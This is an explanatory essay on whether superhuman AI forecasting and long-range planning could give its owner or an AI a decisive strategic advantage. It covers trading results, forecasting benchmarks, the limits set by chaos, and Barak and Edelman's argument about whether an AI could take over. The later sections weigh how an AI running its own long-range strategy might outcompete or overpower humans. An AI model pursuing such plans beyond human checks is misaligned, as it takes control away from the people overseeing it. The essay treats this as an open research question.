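$$g=p\ln\frac{p}{m}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-m},$$

which is zero when $p=m$. The best forecaster in the world makes nothing from a price that is already right. A bookmaker's cut also hurts a small edge badly. If a winning dollar earns 90 cents instead of a dollar, the gambler who wins 55% of the time needs about 615 bets to double his money instead of 138.

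Kelly also assumed that the gambler could reinvest his profits. He mentions a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week, so his money never grows exponentially. The online tutorial *The Kelly Criterion* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who starts with \$100 and bets \$1 on heads 300 times can expect to make \$60. If they bet 20% of their money each time instead, they typically end up with about \$42,000. The forecasts are equally good in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from being able to make bigger and bigger bets.

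### The trading results so far

Kalshi is an American prediction market where people trade contracts that pay \$1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Theo Summer, who co-founded the forecasting company Preseen, used AI tools to turn \$35 into \$1.9 million there in seven months. The Hindustan Times puts the final figure at \$1.94 million, about 55,000 times his starting sum. A bettor who won 60% of even-money bets and sized them by the Kelly criterion would need about 540 bets to match that, or two or three a day. A decent edge could therefore produce this result, given enough bets and a very small starting sum.

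Astral Codex Ten asked the founder whether he could repeat that return over another seven months, which would have turned \$1.94 million into more than \$100 billion. He said no because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him.

People know about this result because it was so extreme. The Hindustan Times calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. In a fair game with no fees, a gambler with no skill has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of turning \$35 into \$1.94 million, whatever their strategy. If a million people tried, at most about eighteen would succeed by luck on average. Far fewer people have probably tried, and the winner builds forecasting systems for a living, so luck alone is a poor explanation. But the most successful of many skilled traders has usually been lucky as well.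 Estimating what such a system earns would require the results of everyone who started with \$35 and a promising bot, including those who lost their money.

FutureSearch, another company that sells AI forecasts, publishes its losing bets too. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that its Kalshi portfolio had gained 6% since June on an initial \$100,000. FutureSearch (2026) gives a gain of 5.9% from 9 June to 11 August. At that point it had 70 open positions and none of its bets had been decided, so the gain depended heavily on the latest market prices.

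FutureSearch's simulated portfolios have run for longer. By the same date, a simulated \$100,000 on Kalshi had gained 49.8% since February, while another \$100,000 on Polymarket, a rival market, had lost 19.6% since April. Together they had made about \$30,000, nearly \$27,000 of it from one bet against the favourite in Seoul's mayoral election. FutureSearch had given the favourite an 87% chance of winning when the market price implied 90%, so by its own forecast the bet's expected profit was only about \$900. Without that bet, the two portfolios together would have roughly broken even.

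Beating the stock market would be worth much more. Astral Codex Ten mentions a founder of FutureSearch who claimed to be beating it by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, meaning one that shouldn't rise or fall with the market. By FutureSearch's own figures, a simulated portfolio based on forecasts it made in August 2025 returned 27.5% over the following year, while the S&P 500 index returned 23.5%. So the 25% was probably close to the total return, and the lead over the index was 4 percentage points. The portfolio moved only about half as much as the index when the market rose or fell, and after adjusting for this, FutureSearch puts its extra return at 10.9% a year. That is impressive if it lasts, but it comes from one set of forecasts over one year, before trading commissions and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against them.

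### Finding someone to take the other side

Kelly's gambler can always find someone to take his bet, however rich he gets, but real markets often have too few offers for a bet of the size he wants. FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* (2026) describes the company's attempt to invest a simulated \$100,000 using the actual offers on Kalshi. Out of 153 markets, it found 24 where its forecast differed enough from the price to bet. It could fill only 8 of those positions completely, and about half the money stayed uninvested. Its forecast differed most from the market price on whether SpaceX would make more than 12 launches that month, which the company thought 45% likely and the market priced at 6%. Kelly's rule would have the company stake about 41% of its money on such a bet, but it could place only \$60.

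This is probably because a price can stay badly wrong when hardly anyone is trading. Most of the money on prediction markets is also in areas where a general forecaster has little advantage. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. FutureSearch explains in *The Opportunity* that its system skips sport and cryptocurrencies because specialised traders have an edge there.

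Larger markets can absorb larger bets, but trading in them reveals the forecast to others. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), model a market in which any trader can pay to learn part of what a risky asset will return. Informed traders buy when the news is good, which pushes up the price. Everyone else sees the high price and infers that somebody has good news. Informed traders profit only because the price also moves for unrelated reasons, such as changes in how much of the asset is for sale, so the others can't be sure of that inference.

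As more traders pay for information, each of them gains less from it, because the price reveals more of it and fewer uninformed people are left to trade with. If there were no noise, the price would reveal everything and nobody would pay for information. But then the price would contain no information, and someone could profit by paying for it again. Grossman and Stiglitz therefore think that perfectly efficient markets are impossible when information is costly.

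In their model, prices become more informative when information gets better or cheaper, and markets become thin when nearly everybody is informed. So if many traders get good AI forecasters, most of the profit from having one should disappear. People without a forecaster can also use the prices for free. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) finds that Kalshi's prices already give researchers and policymakers a valuable, continuously updated benchmark for expectations about the economy.

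A single owner of a much better forecaster would earn more than this suggests. Grossman and Stiglitz assume many small, competing traders, whereas a sole owner could trade slowly and hide its trades in the market's noise. It would keep its earnings even after rivals caught up. The amount would depend on how long its forecaster stayed ahead and how much other people were willing to bet.

### Profits that add nothing to total wealth

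Hirshleifer's objection applies even to a trader who can bet as much as he likes. Hirshleifer imagines a community of identical people who can trade corn but can't produce it. Each has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the year is good (a 60% chance) or 80 if it is bad. They can also trade claims on next year's corn. A claim that pays one unit if next year is good costs 0.3 units today, and a claim that pays one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

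Suppose one person privately learns that the year will be good. He sells his claim to 80 units of corn in a bad year, which he knows is worthless, for 40 units, and uses those to buy another 133 units of good-year corn. He will have 333 units instead of 200, and his neighbours will have 133 fewer between them. If everybody had heard the news at once, prices would have changed immediately and everyone would have kept their original 200, so the community as a whole should pay nothing for the information.

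When people can also produce corn, public forecasts become useful because farmers can plant the right crop, but private forecasts may still not be useful. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow either 25 extra units in a good year or 24 in a bad one. Someone who privately knows that the year will be good should still plant the bad-year crop, because he can sell the claim to it for 12 units, compared with only 7.5 for the good-year crop. Production improves only when the news spreads. Once he has placed his bets, he has a reason to spread it, because the news will move prices in his favour.

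Economists still worry about this. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that information has become much cheaper to acquire and process, and that proposed policies range from subsidies for gathering it to taxes on trading. But whether the profits benefit society hardly matters for decisive advantage, because taking a rival's corn increases the lead over that rival more than growing the same amount would. The winner's gains are limited because he can take only what other people have staked, and they can stop betting.

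Hirshleifer adds that a speculator may have too little money to profit much from what he knows. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, spent years and a great deal of money trying to defend his patent. He could also have speculated in cotton or in the land that grew it, because he was the first person to know that cotton was about to become much cheaper to process. But many other things could have moved those prices, so it would have been imprudent to bet everything he had on the effect of his machine.

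Hirshleifer calls a weather forecast foreknowledge, because everybody will learn the weather eventually and the forecaster gains only by knowing it sooner. A new alloy, by contrast, stays unknown unless somebody looks for it. Prediction in the broad sense includes working out the properties of materials that nobody has made yet. A predictor that could do this would give its owner new things to build as well as better bets, so the case for a decisive advantage from prediction is much stronger than it would be for forecasting alone.

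### When other people know about the forecaster

A free forecast can never hurt a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but it can do harm once other people react to it. Hirshleifer describes a community of cautious people with different holdings who would pay an outsider *not* to announce next year's harvest before they had traded, because once they knew which holdings were worthless, it would be too late to share the risk.

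Private knowledge can hurt its owner in a similar way. Suppose an airline will make \$10 million if fuel is cheap and nothing if it is expensive, while a refinery will make the reverse, and both outcomes are equally likely. Both would rather have a certain \$5 million than take the risk, so they can agree in advance to split the total. If the airline secretly knows what the price will be, it signs only when fuel is going to be expensive, and makes \$7.5 million on average. But if the refinery learns that the airline has a forecaster, it will refuse to sign, because the airline would only want the deal when the refinery was going to lose by it. The airline then makes either \$10 million or nothing, which leaves it worse off than it would be without a forecaster.

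So an owner who wants to profit from a superhuman forecaster has a good reason to keep it secret. Secrecy is difficult for a company that sells forecasts, because it needs a public record of success to attract customers.

### From forecasts to decisions

A government that knows a rival will back down in a crisis can press its demands and get what it wants. It doesn't need anyone to take the other side of a bet, so thin markets don't limit this use of prediction, and the gains could be far larger than anything available on Kalshi. The difficulty is getting the government to act on the forecast.

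Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they can move fast when they see a way to make money. Other organisations are starting to buy them too. Mantic, a British forecasting company, has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios of how regulation might develop. A ministry may have to persuade a cabinet before it can act on a changed probability, which a hedge fund can do within minutes.

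Astral Codex Ten is pessimistic about the effect on politics, because governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and they would ignore an AI expert too. The blog's author asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. His movement had recently put money and energy into bringing about such a treaty, and he stayed hopeful because he thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. He may well be right, and even a 1% chance can be worth pursuing if enough is at stake. But because he was going to disregard the forecast whatever it was, even an accurate one was of no use to him.

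## How well AI systems forecast now

The best AI forecasters of 2026 are language models inside a scaffold, which is software that directs their searches and sub-tasks and combines their answers. On questions that resolve within a few months, they are about as accurate as professional human forecasters. People disagree about whether they are as accurate as superforecasters, whose tested records are far better than most forecasters'. Hardly anyone has tested AI forecasters on the questions that matter most to a strategist.

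### From a question to a probability

In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked AI systems whether OpenAI would file papers for a stock market listing before 15 March. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, describes the system built by Cassi AI, one of the strongest entrants in such tests. It would handle the question about OpenAI roughly like this:

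1. A model splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether OpenAI has hired banks and how long other companies took to file, and writes search queries for each.
2. The software runs the searches and collects up-to-date news and data.
3. It throws out whatever is irrelevant or old.
4. Several different models read what is left, and each gives a probability with its reasons.
5. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

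GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 contest between bots, runs several search services at once and takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to settle the question. Metaculus's own bots are much simpler. Each gets a summary of the news and a prompt to answer as a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. Before answering, it must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario leading to each possible answer. The prompt includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

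Combining several forecasts helps because different forecasters make different mistakes. Suppose each of $k$ forecasts has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging four forecasts removes only 15% of the variance, and adding more can never remove over 20%. If the correlation is 0.3, averaging four removes over half. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source entrant in the spring contest, included xAI's Grok in his set of models because its errors correlate weakly with the others'.

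The main advantage of these systems is how much they can read. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that an AI can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. AI forecasters also make some strange mistakes. They can't open certain web pages that people read easily, they sometimes misapply probability, and they can be too confident in their own reasoning.

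### A disputed claim in 2024

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, claimed in September 2024 that its AI system could forecast at a superhuman level. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). But the researchers had adjusted the system's probabilities with a formula that corrects for general over- or underconfidence, and they had not adjusted the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the system scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd. Critics also suspected that the system's searches had found articles written after the events. The AI researcher Danny Halawi checked the claim on a different set of questions and did not find superhuman performance.

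Developers still test their forecasting systems on past events. The Hindustan Times explains that they can give a model a snapshot of old data and rerun the same question as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person. This works well for improving a system, but it doesn't reliably show that the system beats people, because a single later article that leaks into the data can reveal the answer.

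### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using only questions about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and continually adds new questions. Epoch AI notes that no model can have seen the answers in its training data, because they don't exist yet.

Half of the questions are "dataset" questions, which software generates from regularly updated sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and are more often about one-off events. The Institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because language models have an advantage in looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before.

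AI systems matched superforecasters on the dataset questions in May 2026. In July the Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity overall, and Cassi AI's system ranked first among them. According to the Institute's test, if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

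A high p-value can't show that two forecasters are equal, because a test with too few questions can produce one even if the forecasters differ. The Institute says that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and that the results fit parity better than AI being ahead. In its ranking, Cassi's system was also the first AI system to place above the superforecasters on market questions.

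The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters, who made a single set in July 2024. The Institute still uses that set. To account for the two years since, it adjusts for how hard each question was, and it acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the comparison because the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, argue with each other and revise. It cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a lot to lose if an AI can replace them, but its objections are reasonable.

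A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update from October 2025, complained that the comparison was unfair to AI. The human score comes from a group's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. The complaint has some force, because taking the median gave the superforecasters much of the benefit of combining many forecasts, but they did not have the benefit of discussing the questions with each other. The complaint also applies less to Cassi's system than to a single model, because that system combines several models.

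Human forecasters now use AI for research, so a superforecaster in 2026 is probably better than the same person was in 2024. The 2024 forecasts are still a reasonable baseline for testing whether AI can replace unaided people, and perhaps a cleaner one than new forecasts would be. But a state whose rival has an AI forecaster would have AI too, and the 2024 forecasts don't measure how an AI working alone compares with a team that uses one.

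Good Judgment also dislikes the questions. It argues that two of the "market" questions, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but the results are not out yet. Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 design to have the same faults, and would prefer a continuing contest with updated forecasts and questions from real decision-makers.

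### Beating a price that is free

Everyone who answers a market question on ForecastBench can see a recent market price for it. An entrant could therefore do quite well by copying the price, and some nearly do. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

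Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, calculates how much copying is worth. The Institute reports results on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. On 11 August 2026 the scores on market questions were:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| Plain models that don't see the price | 51.5 |
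| Plain models that see the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copies the later price, from the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median, from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The plain models, which have no scaffold, forecast barely better than a coin toss when they aren't given the market price. Even when they are given it, their forecasts are less accurate than the price itself.

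The scale itself can mislead. Let $C$ be the market's average Brier score and $a$ the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions. The published score is

$$100\left(1-\sqrt{C+a}\right).$$

The superforecasters have $a=-0.0173$, which gives a score of 75.6 when $C=0.0769$. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, reported that they led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8. Their forecasts have not changed since then, but newer questions were harder for the market, which raised $C$ and lowered their score by nearly five points. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are from the same day.

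Dominus then tests whether each of 527 forecasters differs from the market. With so many tests, some forecasters will look good by luck. After a standard correction for this, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without the correction, Cassi's system ($p=0.004$) and the superforecasters ($p=0.017$) were significantly better. About 90 forecasters were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had a real edge, about two would still look better by luck, which matches the number that did.

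Dominus thinks the two uncorrected results still deserve attention because other people had singled out these forecasters before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the Institute chose as its standard in 2024, but a much weaker one for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

The claim that no forecaster reliably beat the price it was shown is a little unfair, because the test compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, ten days later. That newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843, so a forecaster could improve on the price it was shown and still fail the test. However, a system that searches the web may find the newer price.

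Good Judgment also describes a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision they were certain of a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was for a time below 90%. They were right, but going from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064. With gains this small and only about eight decisions a year, the test is weak evidence about judgment in general.

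Matching the market gives no advantage over rivals who can see the same price. Equally good forecasts could be very useful on questions that have no market, such as whether a particular general would obey an order to attack, but there the AI would have no price to start from. ForecastBench's organisers have measured how well their own plain models forecast without a price, but there is no such comparison for Cassi's system or the other leading entrants.

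### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's tournaments are better evidence on this point because Metaculus hides the human forecasts from the bots. It combines the forecasts of ten "Pros", professional forecasters with strong records, and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. The bots could still find related market prices elsewhere, but they can't copy the Pros.

Metaculus scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, an average score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. A score of zero means the teams were equally good.

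| Season | Bot team against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

In mid-2025, Metaculus saw no clear sign that bots were catching up. In July 2026, Good Judgment still wrote that the Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published that September, showed that the margin had almost disappeared in the spring season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an even smaller gap in the next season, with a p-value of 0.935, which implies the rough interval in the table. The change between the two 2026 seasons is far too small to count as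 progress.

The Pros still look better in some respects. In spring they outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, and the result was close only because the bots won by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did by summer.

Combining bots' forecasts helps only if the bots are good. The best spring bot scored −4.51 alone against the Pro team, and small teams of top bots did somewhat better. But when Wilson combined all 274 summer bots, the combined forecast scored −12.08. The averaging formula is based on the assumption that every forecaster has errors of the same size, and adding many weak bots to strong ones makes the combined forecast worse.

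AI systems have done best in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. In the cup that ended on 5 September 2026, they came first, second and fifth. No AI system had won before. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, by his own estimate, with a couple of thousand dollars for data and computing power. It beat four startups that had raised over \$15 million between them.

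A cup has about fifty questions, which leaves a lot to luck. On the 99 shared questions of spring 2026, a typical Pro's average score had a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so with fifty it would be about

$$7\times\sqrt{\frac{99}{50}}\approx10\ \text{points}.$$

The best and worst of the ten Pros were only 7 points apart. If the cup's leaders are as close in skill as the Pros, their finishing order is mostly luck. Preseen's fall from third in the spring cup to outside the top five in the summer one does not mean that its system got worse. Liang's victory is therefore poor evidence that his bot is better than the startups' systems.

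Luck is a much worse explanation for AI taking three of the top five places, because three mediocre systems are very unlikely to get that lucky at once. But the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world, and the scoring rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which favors programs that can update their forecasts at any hour. Telling the Future calls the cups "exhibition results" for this kind of comparison. Metaculus's next cup runs until 1 January 2027.

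### Forecasts of what a decision would cause

Nearly all of these questions are about whether something will happen. A strategist more often wants to know what will happen *if* they do something. Questions of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" are called conditional. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional question means. The Institute's experts expect gradual improvement. In November 2026 they still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an ordinary intelligent person.

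Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country is secretly preparing to invade its neighbour. A foreign ministry that watches it closely will impose sanctions 80% of the time if it is preparing and 10% of the time if it isn't. The country invades 50% of the time if it has prepared and 5% of the time if it hasn't, and the sanctions make no difference at all. Then

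$$P(\text{invasion}\mid\text{sanctions})=\frac{0.2\times0.8\times0.5+0.8\times0.1\times0.05}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.1}=35\%,$$

while the chance of an invasion without sanctions is about 7%. Both forecasts are exactly right. A minister who reads them as advice will conclude that sanctions make war five times as likely, when in fact they do nothing. The forecaster has treated the sanctions as evidence of what the ministry knows.

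One remedy is to ask for more detailed forecasts. If the forecaster considers only the cases in which the country is preparing to invade, the answer is 50% with or without sanctions, and the false effect disappears. Ten yes-or-no facts like this one make 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast them all, but Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI could do it for somewhat more money. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The remedy also depends on somebody thinking of the right facts.

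FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* takes another approach, limiting forecasts to decisions that meet four conditions: one person decides, the forecaster knows everything relevant that this person knows, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. The decision then reveals little that the forecaster didn't already know, so the conditional forecast should be close to a causal one. This might suit a grant-maker choosing between applications, one of the uses FutureSearch suggests. It suits a foreign ministry much less, because several people share the decision and some have intelligence they won't give to an outside company's software.

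Causal forecasts are still hard to grade, because only one of the possible choices is ever made. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) addresses this problem by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the *Civilization* series, in which players build rival civilisations. The AI gets a fixed report on the state of a game and forecasts what will happen later. The researchers then let the game continue and score the forecasts. To test causal forecasts, they run two copies of a game that differ by one deliberate change. If a player goes to war in only one copy, either the change or chance is responsible, and repeated runs can average out the effect of chance.

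The game also quickly produces rare events and distant outcomes that would take years to collect from the real world. Real governments are far more complicated than Freeciv's players, so an AI's accuracy in the game is weak evidence of its accuracy in politics. The hope in Astral Codex Ten is that the *difference* between the AI's ordinary and causal forecasts will be similar in the game and in politics. That is plausible if the AI's problem is confusion about cause and effect, but less so if it is ignorance of how governments react. A bad result in Freeciv would therefore be more informative than a good one.

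### Distant events and unasked questions

There is even less evidence about long-range forecasts. Few ForecastBench questions had resolved when Good Judgment looked in April 2026, and most of those had the shortest horizons. The Metaculus Cup lasts only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better over periods of years, but the Hindustan Times notes that good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check. A 2015 study of human forecasters by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away, but 300 days is still far shorter than the decades over which states compete.

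By the time anyone can score an AI system's ten-year forecast, the system will be long obsolete. Astral Codex Ten suggests instead removing everything recent from an AI's knowledge and asking it about the years that followed. If researchers did this by training it only on old text, it would probably be weaker than current systems because it would have much less to learn from, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

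In all of these tests, somebody other than the forecaster chose the questions. A forecaster that would have put the chance of a strait closing at 40% is no help to a ministry if neither the ministry nor the AI thinks to ask about it. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced systems can now formulate their own questions about the future and then answer them. He was describing his own industry's products, and the leaderboards don't measure whether the questions were worth asking. Telling the Future argues that decision-makers get little from the probability of a single outcome, and also need to know why it is likely, what would change it and what else they could do. An AI that can answer follow-up questions quickly and cheaply should be much better at providing this than a panel of experts who take weeks to convene.

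## How far prediction and long-range planning can exceed the best humans

AI forecasters have roughly caught up with professionals. They may soon become far better, as chess programs did, or they may stay near this level because events can't be predicted much more accurately. Prediction could give a decisive strategic advantage only if AI goes much further, because a better forecaster would add little against a rival whose ordinary analysts already come close to the best possible forecast.

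### Limits from missing information

The irreducible error, which no amount of thinking would remove, depends on what the forecaster can observe. Suppose an election is a toss-up until someone takes a cheap poll, which moves the government's chance of winning to either 80% or 20%. A forecaster who makes perfect use of the poll has an expected Brier score of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ and can't improve on it without more information.

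An expensive poll moves the chance to 90% or 10%. An analyst who has seen this poll, but timidly says 80% instead of 90% and 20% instead of 10%, has an expected score of

$$(0.8-0.9)^2+0.9\times0.1=0.10.$$

An overly cautious analyst with a good poll can forecast an election better than a perfect reasoner with a less accurate one. Likewise, a state with spies, satellites and reliable statistics may forecast better than a cleverer rival that has only newspapers. But even the best poll would leave some uncertainty, because voters can change their minds on the way to the polling station.

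### How fast errors grow

The argument that prediction has limits rests mostly on chaos. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. Weather is the usual example, because forecasters have far fewer measurements than they would need to describe the atmosphere fully, and small initial errors grow until the forecast is no better than the seasonal average. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who thinks this limits how intelligent anything can be. He argues that an intelligent decision depends on predicting its results, and that past some point uncertainty overwhelms the prediction however much computing power the forecaster has.

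A short calculation shows how severe the problem can be. Suppose a forecast starts with an error $e_0$, the error doubles every period, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $E$. After $n$ periods the error is $e_0\,2^n$, so the forecast stays useful for

$$n=\log_2\frac{E}{e_0}$$

periods. A forecaster who measures the starting point a thousand times more precisely begins with an error of $e_0/1000$, and gets

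$$\log_2\frac{1000\,E}{e_0}=n+\log_2 1000\approx n+10.$$

So a thousandfold gain in precision buys only about ten more periods of foresight:

| Gain in precision | Extra periods of foresight |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 10 |
| 1 million times | 20 |
| 1 billion times | 30 |

The value of those ten periods depends on their length. If errors double every two days, ten periods add less than three weeks of foresight. If errors in forecasting a country's politics doubled every year, they would add a decade, which would be very valuable to any foreign ministry. Nobody seems to have measured a doubling time for politics. It probably varies by subject, since a cabinet can fall in a week while a population takes decades to age.

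Some things can also be predicted despite chaos. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will be warmer than January. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but no one could have worked out how. Someone in 1900 could still have forecast that industrial countries would build much more destructive weapons, and that might have been more useful to a general than the name of a future dictator.

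Philip Tetlock, who ran the research that identified superforecasters, makes a similar point about the attacks of 11 September 2001. He has plenty of evidence that superforecasters do well on the sort of question that followed the attacks, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden, but none that they could have foreseen the attacks themselves.

### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

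In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman apply the argument from limits to long-range planning. They accept that AI will far surpass today's humans in many fields, but they doubt that an AI with its own long-range plans would overpower people who also have powerful AI tools.

They distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company can judge a ten-year strategy only by carrying it out. They call a goal long-term if it needs about as much planning as taking over the world, in both time and the number of people involved. AI systems with short-term goals therefore include those that write software, drive cars or trade shares.

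Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers competing against a firm that AI runs entirely. The all-AI firm has a large advantage only if AI is much better than humans at setting long-range strategy, the one job the other firm leaves to a human. They think it won't be. Tetlock advises forecasters to work on questions that fall between "clocklike" ones, which a simple rule can answer, and "cloudlike" ones, where even the best methods do no better than chance. If long-range strategy is mostly cloudlike, extra intelligence does little to improve it.

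They also distinguish two ways of using AI at the top of a company. An AI adviser would simulate a decision's effects and explain the decision in terms of something people can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers could then check whether market share grew. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy that has no short explanation. Similarly, a chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply, and the only full justification is an enormous tree of moves. A board would have to trust the AI chief executive's strategy for years before seeing any benefit.

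This is a good argument against elaborate plans that depend on a long chain of guesses about what others will do. It is weaker against an AI that, like some successful executives, has excellent judgment it can't explain. Barak and Edelman admit they can't rule out such an AI, but they saw no evidence for it in the AI systems of 2022.

They give a separate reason why long-range planners would be hard to build. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and gets a reward when they succeed. If the reward comes only at the end and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 1 in 23,000 gets through 1,000. The system would then have almost no successes to learn from. Developers can avoid some of this by rewarding progress along the way, but for a ten-year strategy they often don't know what progress looks like.

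The history of chess weakens the case for the firm with the human chief executive. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since programs improved sharply with AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything. A human chief executive might likewise help for some years and then only slow the firm down. The thought experiment adds little support of its own, because Barak and Edelman would answer this objection by saying that business is much less predictable than chess, which is the assumption the two firms were meant to make plausible.

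One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that humans can't match, while Barak and Edelman have to show that none exists. Elsewhere, a critic argued that most long-range planning consists of short pieces of reasoning about distant questions. Someone planning a campaign lists options, looks for flaws and revises, each of which takes minutes or hours. If so, superhuman skill at short tasks would give an AI much of the skill it needs for long-range planning, though it would still have trouble learning which plans work over decades.

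Even if Barak and Edelman are right, they have not ruled out a decisive strategic advantage. They expect a world in which all sides have advanced technology and no single system dominates. But if one state had much better short-term AI than its rival, it could write software, break codes and design weapons faster, and would not need a brilliant long-term plan to win.

### What Swedish test scores show

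Barak and Edelman support their argument with data on Swedish men, who took cognitive tests when they were assessed for the army. The figures come from research by Dal Bó and colleagues, and the scores are in standard deviations above the average:

| Occupation | Average test score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
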